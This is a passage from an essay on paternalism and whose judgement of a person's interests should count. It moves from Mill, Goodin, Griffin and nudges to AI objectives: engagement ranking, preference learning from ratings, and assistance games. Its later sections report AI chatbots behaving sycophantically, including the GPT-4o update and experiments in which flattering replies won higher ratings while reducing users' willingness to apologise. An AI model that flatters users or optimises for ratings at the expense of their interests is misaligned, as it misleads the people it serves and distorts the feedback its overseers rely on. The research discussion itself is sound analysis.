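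Someone who restricts a stranger's options in this way may happen to be right, since many people regret their impatience. But the decision is based on very little information about the stranger. A man with a debt due on Friday has a good reason to take less money now, and someone who thinks everyone should wait will remove his best option. The experiment is evidence about why people interfere, but the participants' belief that they were helping does not show how often they were.

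People's judgements about what matters in life also reflect their own circumstances. In *Better the devil you know*, Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021) asked 4,000 people in Britain and the United States to trade off happiness against physical health. Happier people were more likely to choose happy lives, and healthier people to choose healthy ones. If that carries over to decisions for others, a healthy but unhappy official will tend to put health first for everybody. The finding should also make us a little suspicious of a person's own ranking, because she may simply be attached to what she has. But it does not make the official's ranking any better for her. The disagreement between patients and the public over health states showed how much can depend on whose ranking an agency uses.

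Even a high rate of error would not by itself justify trusting somebody else. Suppose 80 out of 100 people choose whichever of two pension plans is better for them, and an expert who knows only the averages would put all 100 in the plan that is better for 70 of them. The expert would put 30 people in the wrong plan, compared with the 20 who would choose wrongly themselves. He does better only if he knows enough about individuals to make exceptions, or decides only where most people go wrong in the same direction.

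The important decisions in Levitt's study may be of that kind. A friend who knew his results could tell someone who has been agonising for months about her job that people in her position who leave tend to be glad they did. The friend would need no special insight into her, since people who made important changes because of a coin toss did better on average than those who stayed put. Testing whether friends know anything beyond such averages would require asking a woman and a friend of hers to predict how satisfied the woman would be in six months if she left and if she stayed, then tossing the coin and seeing whose prediction was closer. Levitt did survey friends and relatives, but after the toss, mostly to check what the participants had done.

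### What people know about themselves

People seem to be good at reporting what they feel now. After 60 seconds in 14°C water, the students' average dial readings were almost the same in the two trials, at 8.44 and 8.34. People are also good at choosing among familiar things, such as fruit, when the choice affects only themselves and they soon find out whether they were right. In these cases the conditions for treating preferences as evidence usually hold, and an outsider who disagrees with someone about whether she likes oranges is almost certainly wrong.

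Adding up feelings over time is much harder, and the colonoscopy patients show that it is hard even right after the event. A person deciding whether to have a long treatment again, or whether a year abroad was worth it, is likely to remember a few striking moments and the ending. Notes she made at the time would help her more than another person's opinion.

People also predict their own actions less well than one might expect. Levitt asked his participants beforehand how likely they were to make the change. When one person's estimate was ten percentage points higher than another's, her chance of changing was only about three to six points higher. Among those who were certain they would change, about 80 per cent of those whose coin came up heads had done so after two months, compared with fewer than half of those whose coin came up tails. Participants predicted themselves better on important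 questions than on minor ones. These errors matter because a choice, such as buying a year's gym membership, is often good for someone only if she follows it through.

Self-knowledge is probably weakest where a person has little experience of the alternative, gets no quick feedback and rarely makes the same decision twice. Leaving a marriage and giving up something she has used every day for years are both decisions of this kind. Other people's experience can be a better guide to how she will feel than her own imagination. But in these decisions people also care about much more than how they will feel, as the students did when they chose between interest and career. The lawyer who wants to write novels might learn more from twenty former lawyers about how lonely and short of money she will be in the second year than she could work out for herself. But none of them can tell her how much loneliness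 a good novel is worth to her, and they would probably disagree about it.

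## When may someone else's judgement replace a person's own?

In *On Liberty*, Mill allows other people to press advice on an adult about her own affairs, even after she has asked them to stop, provided that she makes the final decision. Twenty former lawyers could therefore keep warning the would-be novelist about her second year. Mill thinks she cares more about her own well-being than anyone else does, except perhaps people strongly attached to her, and that she knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. When society overrules her, it must rely on general presumptions about what is good for people. These may be false, and outsiders can easily misapply even the true ones to her case.

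Mill chooses not to rely on any right independent of utility, so his argument depends partly on how well people judge their own interests. Caring about the result is not enough to make someone judge well, since the students who chose the longer pain had every reason to want the shorter one. Knowing one's own feelings and circumstances helps more, but it makes someone like the lawyer a better judge of what matters to her than of what will happen to her.

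In one of Mill's examples, a man is about to cross a bridge that an officer knows to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. The officer may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge might hold, the officer may only warn him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think. An engineer may know better than the man how likely the bridge is to collapse, but only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth, say, a one in ten risk. Similarly, Mill lets the state require a warning label on poison, since no buyer can wish not to know what he has bought, but he objects to requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase.

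Mill also thinks the law should not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery. Part of his reason is that a man's choice is evidence that he finds what he chooses at least endurable, and his staying is further evidence while he remains free to leave. Once he has sold himself, he can't leave, so his staying is no longer evidence. This seems a better way to think about the woman who wanted to join a sect than counting her years of autonomy. Her family should let her join, but the law should ensure she can leave.

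Mill leaves children out of his principle because they still need other people's care. Much less defensibly, he also leaves out what he calls "backward states of society", whose people he thinks a despot may rule for their own improvement. Mill had spent most of his working life at the East India Company, which governed much of India. He requires the despot to aim at improvement and to achieve it, but he doesn't explain who will check that the despot does either.

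### Is each person the best judge?

The political theorist Robert Goodin, who defends utilitarianism as a guide for governments, examines several versions of Mill's principle in *Liberalism and the best-judge principle* (1995). According to the boldest, a person's interests are whatever she says they are. Goodin replies that nobody else could then understand what she was claiming. We can understand that she wants to live near open country without knowing why, but if she says that living there is in her interests, she implies that there is a reason, such as how much hiking matters to her. Anyone who can understand that reason can also assess it. A friend who knew about the hiking could have reached the same conclusion before she said anything.

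People's mistakes often harm others, so we can't always defend leaving a decision to someone on the ground that only she will suffer if she gets it wrong. A driver who misjudges the gap while overtaking a tractor, for example, may injure the people in the oncoming car. Goodin accepts that people should decide for themselves about some goods that depend on their own conviction, such as friendship, since making up with someone because your lawyer recommended it is a poor basis for being friends. That people will have only themselves to blame may be a reason to let them decide, but he doubts that it justifies making them decide. He also cites psychological evidence that people often accept a worse outcome to avoid responsibility for a bad one.

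Goodin concludes that the principle that people are the best judges of their own interests can only be a generalisation about how often they are right, and that it fails in predictable circumstances. People who lack the willpower to pursue a goal may persuade themselves they never wanted it. People also assume accidents happen to others, and find it hard to care about their own old age. He thinks public officials judge better in these cases because they have no failure of their own to excuse, they work with statistics for the whole population, and their institutions outlive any individual. If officials misjudge people's interests too badly, voters can remove them.

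Officials probably do estimate some risks better than the people who take them. But someone who knows the odds is still in the same position as the engineer at the bridge. Elections every few years also give officials a reason to neglect the distant future, although Goodin says that people take a longer view as voters than in private life. He is more convincing about smokers who have tried to quit and failed. He treats their attempts to quit as better evidence of what they want than their buying cigarettes, so he supports discouraging smoking on the basis of an aim that many smokers already have.

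### Parents and governments

A father who knows that one of his daughters would waste any money he gave her can take that into account when he divides money among his children. At the end of *Against the taste model*, Griffin uses a case like this to explain why a parent may act on a view of what is good for a particular child, while a government should be largely neutral between its citizens' views of the good life. No government could learn as much about every citizen as a father knows about his children without intruding terribly on people's lives. And because very different lives can be equally good, a government cannot make up for its ignorance by applying one ideal to everybody.

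Griffin adds that his list of goods includes autonomy. Even if only one view of the good life were correct, respect for autonomy would require a fair degree of neutrality. Governments also have a different job from parents. Choosing a present for someone requires knowing her tastes, but governments mainly solve problems of cooperation and look after the institutions within which people lead their lives. A government that stays out of controversial questions is also more likely to keep the peace.

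If officials could learn a lot about people without bothering them, the reasons about knowledge would weaken, but those about autonomy and the job of government would not. Griffin doesn't think any of these reasons justifies complete neutrality. In his view, governments may promote more than the all-purpose means, such as income, that people need for almost any plan of life, as long as they don't become too controversial. When governments compare how well off citizens are, they should generally use things that all citizens consider valuable. He suspects that a measure of well-being suited to one person's decisions about her own life will be the wrong one for dividing resources among millions of people.

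His warning against confusing respect for autonomy with concern for quality of life applies here too. Suppose an old man refuses to leave a damp house, and the council respects his decision. If it also records his refusal as proof that the house is good for him, it will see no reason to offer him repairs.

### When overruling someone pays

A small model shows how accuracy and the value of choosing combine. Suppose a woman must choose between two options, and the better one would make her life go better by L. She picks it with probability p, and an outsider would pick it with probability q. Choosing for herself is worth a to her. If we count the worse option as zero, her expected well-being is pL + a when she decides and qL when he does. Always following the outsider therefore changes her expected well-being by

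(q − p)L − a.

Let p be 0.75, q be 0.85 and a be 2. If L is 10, his better judgement gains her 1 on average, but she loses 2 by not choosing for herself, so he should leave the decision to her. If L is 40, his judgement gains her 4 on average, so following it leaves her 2 better off. The gain and the loss are equal when L is 20.

Advising her can be better than either overruling her or leaving her to decide without advice. If hearing his reasons raised her accuracy to 0.82, she would gain 2.8 at L = 40 and still make the decision herself. Overruling her after that would leave her 0.8 worse off, because his greater accuracy would add only 1.2 and being overruled would take away 2. This supports Mill's preference for persistent advice over force, at least with people who listen.

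The outsider could also let her choose and step in only when he disagrees. Suppose she is right 75 per cent of the time, he is right 85 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. He will be right and she will be wrong in 0.25 × 0.85 of decisions, or about 21 per cent. She will be right and he will be wrong in 0.75 × 0.15, or about 11 per cent. So he is right in only about 65 per cent of their disagreements. An expert who cites his general record when someone rejects his advice therefore overstates how likely he is to be right.

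Even so, she loses less if he steps in only when they disagree than if he decides everything. The outcomes are equally good, but he overrides her in only about a third of decisions, for an average loss of 0.65. He would then do her some good even at L = 10. But this assumes that she keeps the full value of choosing whenever he agrees with her. The recluse did not quite have that full value, because his sister would have blocked any move except the one he made.

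### How the theories change the figures

A theory of well-being helps determine which option is better, and so how often each person is right about it. It also determines whether choosing has any value of its own. Suppose the recluse wants to stay in the cottage, his sister wants to decide for him, and whichever home is better would be worth 40 more to him. Here are some invented figures.

| Theory | His accuracy (p) | Her accuracy (q) | Value of choosing (a) | Effect of letting her decide |
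|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0 | +6 |
| Informed preference | 0.75 | 0.70 | 4 | −6 |
| Griffin's list | 0.60 | 0.75 | 10 | −4 |

The hedonist supposes that the sister has seen how other solitary people felt after moving to the village. Since a is zero, any advantage in accuracy is enough for her judgement to replace his, although his unhappiness at being moved would reduce what he gained. For the informed-preference theorist, the sister has the harder task of working out what he would want if he knew village life well, and he may be better at this than she is. In this example he also wants to decide for himself, and fulfilling that desire is worth 4.

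Griffin might agree with the hedonist about how accurate each sibling is, because the sister appreciates close relations and her brother may not. Griffin would still tell her to leave her brother alone, because he counts autonomy as a separate good. If the stake were 80, the same accuracy would produce a gain of 12, and Griffin would have to weigh the case for moving the brother more seriously. On the simplest desire theory, the sister could correct only her brother's mistakes about facts, as Ron's doctor could correct Ron's.

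Dworkin's requirement that a person endorse what is good for him also changes the calculation. Suppose the recluse would endorse whatever he chose himself, but would endorse his sister's decision only with probability e. Her decision is then worth eqL to him on average. If p is 0.75 and q is 0.85, overruling him benefits him only if e is above about 0.88, even if choosing has no value in itself. If he had a right to decide, these figures would be the same, but his sister would not be allowed to overrule him.

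### Outsiders who may be wrong or have something to gain

High stakes, which people often cite to justify interference, support it in the model only if the outsider is the better judge. They increase both the benefit of following a good adviser and the harm of following a bad one. If q is 0.65 instead of 0.85, for example, following the outsider leaves the woman 6 worse off when L is 40 and 42 worse off when L is 400.

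We usually don't know which kind of adviser we have. If q is equally likely to be 0.85 or 0.65, its average is 0.75, the same as her own accuracy. Always following the outsider then gains nothing on average and loses a, however large the stake. The earlier evidence of people's errors gives us a rough idea of p in some kinds of decision but little idea of q, because researchers have tested choosers far more often than the people who would choose for them. An outsider's confidence is a poor substitute for such a test. He could improve his judgement by finding out more about the woman, but if this raised q from 0.80 to 0.85 at a stake of 40, it would be worth doing only if the intrusion harmed her by less than 2.

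An outsider's own interests can lower q without his being incompetent. Imagine a financial adviser who would pick the better of two plans 85 per cent of the time if he thought only of his client. In a fraction s of cases he follows his commission instead, and then picks the better plan only half the time, by luck. His effective accuracy is

0.85(1 − s) + 0.5s.

If the adviser follows his commission in 30 per cent of cases, his accuracy is 0.745, slightly below the client's own 0.75. When L is 40 and choosing for oneself is worth 2, his advice is worth imposing only if he follows his commission in fewer than about one case in seven. If the commission is highest on the plans that are worst for clients, he has to follow it even less often.

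Mill worried about people who make a living from other people's weaknesses. He thought adults must be free to gamble, but he could not decide whether anyone should be free to keep a gambling house. If people may do something, it seems that others may encourage them to do it. But the keeper of a gambling house has a financial interest in encouraging gambling, and Mill saw considerable force in the argument that people should make up their own minds without his influence. He concluded that drink sellers' interest in promoting excess justified regulating them more strictly. The same suspicion should apply to people who restrict choices. A minister who taxes drink gains revenue from it, and a relative who opposes a marriage may expect to inherit.

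### Nudges

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommend arranging choices so that people are better off "as judged by themselves", without forbidding any option or significantly changing its cost. A cafeteria might put the fruit where customers see it before the cake. An employer might enrol staff in a pension plan automatically and let anyone leave.

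The pension example shows how a default can do better than compulsion. Suppose 70 out of 100 employees would be better off saving, while the other 30 need the money to pay off debts. If employees have to apply to join, perhaps 40 of the 70 will and none of the 30, so 70 people will have the right arrangement. Compulsory saving also suits 70. If the employer enrols everyone and only 20 people leave, all of them with debts, 90 have the right arrangement. The employer does not need to know who has debts, because employees with debts can decide for themselves to leave.

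But defaults work largely because people don't get round to changing them, and this keeps the people whom the plan harms in it as well as the 70. If only five of the people with debts leave, the total falls to 75, and 25 people are losing money that they need. A default is therefore best when the people it doesn't suit can easily notice this and leave.

Thaler and Sunstein argue that some influence is unavoidable, because the cafeteria has to put the food somewhere. This is true, but it does not show that the manager should arrange the food according to her view of what is good for the customers, since she could arrange it alphabetically instead. Mill's label on the poison gives buyers a fact to consider, whereas moving the cake changes what customers do without giving them a reason to do it. A customer who later learned about the arrangement might not mind, but she would be right that nobody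 had tried to persuade her.

It is also unclear at what point in their lives people should do the judging. A woman whose employer enrols her in a pension at 25 may be glad of it at 65. If she had not been enrolled, she might have spent the money on travelling and been glad of that. Sunstein accepted in *"Better Off, as Judged by Themselves"* (2018) that his standard may not pick out one answer where people would be content with the result of either nudge, or where the nudge shapes what they later prefer. The standard works well when people already know what they want, as a driver using satellite navigation does, or when they admit to a problem of self-control. In those cases the outsider also replaces the least of the person's own judgement.

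### Looking for the preference behind the choice

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) proposes a rule that does not rank two options if a person chooses inconsistently between them, unless there is a reason to disregard some of her choices. It gives the example of American visitors to London who look left before stepping into the road and do not see the traffic coming from the right. We do not infer that they want to be hit, because, as with the man at the bridge, we know what they are trying to do and which fact they have missed.

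The customer in the cafeteria is a harder case. She takes cake when the cake is in front and fruit when the fruit is in front, so the rule does not rank the two. An official can conclude that fruit is better for her only by disregarding the choices she made when the cake was in front, even though she saw both and knew what they were. If he rejects those choices because cake is unhealthy, he is using his own view of her good to decide which of her choices count.

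Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Sugden attack this step in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They say that behavioural economists often treat ordinary psychology as a faulty shell around an inner rational agent. The three ask us to imagine someone with ordinary human feelings but unlimited powers of reasoning, memory and attention. They see no reason why her desires could not still depend on how the food is arranged. She might know that seeing the cake makes her want it, and still want it.

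This criticism seems right about the cake. The sight of food can cause a desire without causing a false belief, and then there is no mistake for better reasoning to correct. People do still make mistakes in other cases, as the visitor to London plainly does. The criticism is most damaging to people who say the customer prefers fruit deep down. A hedonist or an objective-list theorist can still ask which lunch is better for her without assuming she has a settled preference. But they would then have to defend the arrangement by their own theory of what is good for her, and could no longer claim just to be helping her get what she wants.

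### More opportunity instead of better choices

In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden argues that it is in people's interests to have more opportunities to get whatever they may want, and that markets are good at providing these. A customer benefits from a cafeteria that sells both cake and fruit, even if she wants different things on different days, so Sugden thinks the official should stop trying to work out which she truly prefers. He addresses his recommendations to people who regard their choices as their own and don't ask a benevolent official to protect them from those choices.

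This suits someone who shrugs off her inconsistency about lunch better than it suits the smoker who has failed to quit six times, because he may not regard his next cigarette as a welcome opportunity. More options also don't always make people better off, as the cases of Norma and the student on Instagram showed. Mill noticed a similar problem with working hours. Even if every worker would be better off with a nine-hour day, each may have to work ten as long as the others do. A law limiting everybody's hours would carry out the workers' own judgement, but it would also remove an option from each of them.

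Sugden could fairly say that the workers gain the opportunity to work a nine-hour day without losing their jobs. But they also lose the opportunity to work longer, so someone has to decide which matters more, and counting options won't settle it. A utilitarian also cannot treat opportunity as the final aim, because a person might have more opportunities than anyone else and still lead a miserable life. She could accept Sugden's proposal as a rule for governments that know too little to choose well for people, which is close to Griffin's case for neutrality.

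### Serving people's own values

Haybron and Tiberius also think governments should promote well-being without imposing a theory of it. In *Well-Being Policy* (2015), they defend "pragmatic subjectivism", the view that a policy meant to improve people's well-being should promote what those people see as good for them, such as pleasure for a hedonist or excellence for a follower of Aristotle. They base this view on respect for persons, so a government can adopt it without believing that well-being depends on anyone's point of view. Griffin could think that the recluse is wrong about close relations and still agree that the state should not base its policy towards him on that judgement.

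The phrase "as judged by themselves" becomes more definite if it refers only to the values that a person thinks bear on her own well-being, and not to every passing preference. On this reading, if the customer values her health and regards her liking for cake as a nuisance, the manager has a reason to put the fruit in front. If she has no such view, an official's belief that she ought to care more about her health does not give the manager a reason. The same reading separates the smoker who wants to quit from the one who has weighed the risks and enjoys smoking. A cigarette tax may serve the first smoker's values, but it only makes the second poorer.

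Since both men pay the same tax, somebody has to balance their values against each other, and respecting each man isn't enough to determine how. Officials also have to find out what people value, which raises Griffin's worry about intrusion again, though a survey about priorities is much less intrusive than following someone around. People who have learned to value their own subordination pose a harder problem. If a woman sincerely thinks that a good life for her consists in obeying her husband, a government following this approach seems to have a reason to help her obey. As with the slave who values obedience, Tiberius would look for feelings that conflict with this value, and there will often be some. But a government that looked for such conflicts only when it disliked a woman's values would be imposing its own.

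A utilitarian may have to accept some loss of well-being under this approach. Suppose hedonism is true, and a devout man values a life of fasting and discomfort. Funding his monastery could make him worse off than funding a swimming pool that he thinks is frivolous. A utilitarian official who was certain of hedonism would have a reason to build the pool. But the official's judgement is better than the man's only if he is right about both what well-being is and how the pool would affect the man. If he gave hedonism a 60 per cent chance of being true, and was 90 per cent sure that the man would enjoy the pool, he could be only 54 per cent confident that it would benefit the man in the way hedonism describes. He would also need to consider what the pool was worth to the man if hedonism was false, and how much harm it would do to tell him that the state had overruled his preference.

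## Should an automated system pursue people's choices, their ratings or their interests?

The official chooses between the pool and the monastery once, and the devout man can write to complain. A video app chooses what to show a woman next whenever she finishes a clip, and no employee looks at the choice. The people who build such a system have to give it an objective, which is a quantity or rule for ranking the outcomes it can bring about. A computer has no direct measure of whether her life is going better, so they have to decide which record of what people do or say to trust.

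People's behaviour is easier to record than their judgements or goals. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes how Twitter (now X) ranked tweets in April 2023. Its software predicted how likely a user was to respond to each tweet in any of ten ways, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on it for two minutes. A company can also ask people to judge what its system produces. Chatbot developers show a person two answers to the same question and ask which is better, or count the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give. Users can also state a goal, such as learning Spanish or spending no more than half an hour a day on the app.

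A click shows an actual preference, perhaps a very brief one. A rating is a self-assessment of one small part of a person's life, and a stated goal is closer to the values that Haybron and Tiberius want governments to serve. A utilitarian can treat any of these as evidence of the person's interests. But a system whose objective is clicks will pursue them even when they are bad evidence of those interests.

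### Learning what is better from comparisons

Systems that learn from pairwise ratings usually rely on a formula that goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives each option x a score r(x), and then

P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

If two answers have the same score, each wins half the time. An answer that scores one unit higher wins about 73 per cent of the time, and one that scores two units higher wins about 88 per cent. Engineers search for the scores that make the recorded ratings most probable, then train the chatbot to give answers with high scores. With only two options, this amounts to working backwards from the share f of people who prefer a:

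r(a) − r(b) = ln(f/(1 − f)).

The formula allows only for random mistakes, in which a person prefers the lower-scoring answer, and it makes them rarer as the gap between the scores grows. But people's real mistakes often run in one direction. When Kahneman's students chose which cold-water trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 picked the longer one. From these choices the formula gives the longer trial a lead of ln(22/10), or about 0.79, and treats the ten students who chose less pain as the ones who made a mistake. Asking 32,000 students would not correct this if they chose in the same proportions, because the estimate would still be about 0.79, only with much less uncertainty.

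A single set of scores also treats minority preferences as noise. Suppose that 70 employees prefer a pension and 30 with debts prefer cash, and that all of them are right. The formula puts the pension ahead by 0.85 for everyone. Engineers can give people with debts their own scores, but only if they know that debts matter and who has them.

Comparisons between two answers, like Norma's choices, cannot show whether the user would have been better off with neither. For example, a student's preference for one Instagram feed over another doesn't show whether she is glad that Instagram exists.

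We can write the systematic mistake into the formula. Let v(x) be how good an answer is for the user, as before, and m(x) any extra appeal that does her no good, such as flattery. Her ratings then follow

P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + exp(−(v(a) − v(b) + m(a) − m(b)))).

The scores that engineers learn are v + m, where v is an answer's value to her and m is its added appeal. If a flattering answer is worth one unit less to her than a frank one, but flattery adds two units of appeal, she will choose the flattering answer 73 per cent of the time. Separating v from m requires something other than more ratings of the same kind, such as what she thinks of the answer a month later.

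### When a longer visit does less good

Viewing time has a similar defect. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, although she may be hoping he will put it out of reach. In their model, the platform aims only to benefit its users, but it observes how long they stay and not how much they gain.

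Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as having an impulsive side and a reflective side. If an item appeals to her impulsive side, she moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. If it doesn't, her reflective side decides whether to stay. Her reflective side also decides whether to open the app, knowing what her impulsive side is likely to do. Kleinberg and colleagues measure benefit by what the reflective side wants.

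Let g be the average value of an item to her, and w what the same time would be worth to her elsewhere. After each item there is a probability s that she still wants more. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her, but each has a probability m of hooking her impulsive side, which the model's authors call "moreishness". On average she sees 1/(1 − s) items that she wants, gaining g − w from each, and then m/(1 − m) that she doesn't, losing w on each. So

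items viewed = 1/(1 − s) + m/(1 − m)

benefit = (g − w)/(1 − s) − wm/(1 − m).

If the benefit would be negative, she never opens the app. Here are some invented cases with g at 1.5 and w at 1, rounded to whole numbers.

| Content | s | m | Items viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
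| More moreish still | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

The company sees viewing rise from 10 items to 14 in both the second and third rows, although the user gains in one and loses in the other. If it keeps making the content more moreish, viewing rises to 15 items, and she gains nothing. After the next small increase she quits the app, which puzzles the company because her use had kept rising. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the setting with the most viewing always leaves the user with no benefit.

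Moreish content may also be more enjoyable. Suppose g rises by 0.4 times m. Her benefit is then highest, at 6, when m is 0.5 and she views 11 items. Viewing peaks at roughly 19 items, when m is about 0.9, and her benefit there is zero again. Pursuing viewing time would therefore have served her up to a point.

The model identifies the user's interests with her reflective side, which is open to the objection that Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden made to the inner rational agent. She may enjoy an aimless hour and later disapprove of it only out of priggishness. Someone who sided with her impulsive side would consider viewing time better evidence of her interests. But if the reflective side's wishes count for much, a company can't tell how she is doing from viewing time alone, even if it has no interest in advertising revenue.

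Whether she comes back might be better evidence, since in the model her reflective side makes that decision. It is still imperfect, because many of the people who were happier after a month without Facebook had presumably been opening it every day.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

In a journal article published in 2025, Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with what users said about the tweets. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that the ranking software had chosen for each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants read all the tweets in random order and said how each made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

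Participants rated the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking slightly higher overall than those in the chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological list, by 0.18. The engagement ranking's selection was also more partisan, more hostile to the other political side and much angrier. It left readers feeling somewhat worse about their political opponents, and a little happier as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with the chronological list, even though participants in this study preferred the chronological list for political tweets.

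Twitter could instead rank tweets by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking each person's twenty or so tweets and keeping the ten that person rated highest. The result was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both rankings.

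Participants had just read the tweets, so they knew what the tweets were like when they answered. An informed-preference theorist may have to accept that many people really do want to hear less from their opponents. This may or may not be good for them, and a utilitarian also has to count the opponents' well-being. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile one, attacks on the other side fell a great deal, and tweets from the reader's own side did not increase. This rule is rather like Harsanyi's exclusion of malice, since it applies a standard that did not come from the user's own ratings.

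The simulation used only about twenty tweets per person, half of them chosen by the engagement software. A stated-preference ranking that could choose from millions might include civil tweets from the other side that people would be glad to read. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Finally, asking people about individual tweets cannot show whether they benefited from an evening on Twitter.

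### Flattery and the thumbs-up

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reports that OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in its chatbot ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote. The company withdrew the update within days, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the update as "overly flattering or agreeable". Researchers call this tendency sycophancy.

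OpenAI blamed its use of feedback. It trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* says that in this update the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up records how an answer strikes someone on reading it, when flattery works best. The company promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI also concluded it should test for personality faults as it does for safety risks.

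Long-term satisfaction is a better guide only if people eventually see through flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, give some reason to doubt that they do. The 11 models they tested endorsed what users had done or proposed to do 49 per cent more often than people did. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time on average.

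They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. People who got the flattering replies thought themselves more in the right, by 62 and 43 per cent in the imagined quarrels and by 25 per cent in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28 and 21 per cent in the imagined quarrels and by 10 per cent in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a flattering one.

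Participants nonetheless rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In two of the experiments, including the one with real quarrels, they said they were 13 per cent more likely to use the model again for similar questions, and they trusted it more. Many called it objective or honest. A company that went by ratings, trust or return visits would therefore have favoured the flattering model each time. Flattery raises all of these signals, so adding more of the same kind would not help.

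An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), had two experiments. The later version added a third, which repeated the main results with 801 new participants and found that telling people a human had written the reply did not change its effect on their judgement. This is a useful replication, though the same team ran it with the same four quarrels. A reply in *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, accepts that the work establishes a causal link between how developers align their models and how people then behave. This slightly overstates the result, because Cheng and colleagues changed the chatbot's instructions, not its training, and measured mostly what people intended to do.

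The comparison also exaggerates the effect of flattery alone. The researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so part of the difference may come from people losing confidence after criticism. They didn't include a neutral chatbot because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. In the real quarrels, nobody knows who was right, and some users may have owed no apology. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may flatter less. The experiments do show that people rate a chatbot higher when it agrees with them, including in quarrels where most outsiders would disagree with them.

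It is harder to say whether flattery made the participants worse off. A hedonist would want to know how the quarrel turned out. Sumner would ask whether they would still be satisfied with the advice if they learned the chatbot had instructions to agree with them, and I suspect few would be.

### A machine that is unsure what people want

The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks it is a mistake to give a machine a fixed objective. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he proposes that a machine should aim to satisfy people's preferences while remaining uncertain what they are. He and his colleagues model this as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a payoff that depends on the person's preferences, and the machine has to learn those preferences from what she does. The machine then uses her clicks and ratings as evidence of what she prefers and does not aim to collect more of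 them.

This gives the machine a reason to ask before it acts. Suppose a digital assistant could cancel a gym membership that a woman hasn't used for months. There is a 0.6 probability that she has given up on the gym, in which case cancelling is worth 10 to her, and a 0.4 probability that she is about to go back, in which case it is worth −10. Cancelling without asking gains her 2 on average. If the assistant asks first and she always answers correctly, it cancels only when she has given up on the gym, and she gains 6 on average.

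If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 10e, so it is still better if she is wrong less than 40 per cent of the time. Now suppose the assistant has studied her habits and puts the chance that she has given up at 0.95. Acting without asking is then worth 9 and asking is worth 9.5 − 10e, so the assistant should ask only if she is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. The assistant defers to her because it is uncertain and she is well informed, so it has less reason to defer as it learns more about her.

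We would expect that if her choice is only evidence. If deciding for herself is also worth 2 to her, asking is worth 11.5 − 10e, and the assistant should ask if she is wrong less than a quarter of the time. If she has a right to decide, it should ask no matter how often she is wrong.

An assistance game also needs an account of how people make mistakes. If the machine interprets the cold-water students' choices with the comparison formula, it will start out properly uncertain and end up confident that they like the longer pain. Russell's proposal allows for a better account of human error but doesn't supply one.

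### Standards in place of preferences

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences are the wrong target, even for a machine that is uncertain what they are. They reject the view that a system serves one person well by maximising the satisfaction of her preferences, and many people well by doing the same for their combined preferences. They note that defenders of this view, including Russell, already acknowledge difficulties with antisocial preferences, changing preferences and inferring preferences from behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think these difficulties arise because people construct their preferences from their values and reasons. They add that people sometimes have no settled preference between very different goods.

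If the woman choosing between the convent and war reporting has no settled preference, a system that asks her to compare the two lives will still record an answer and give each life a score. A good adviser would talk to her about faith and danger, and might never rank the two lives. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people have preferences at several levels, from passing wants to long-term commitments, and that it is unclear which level should have authority.

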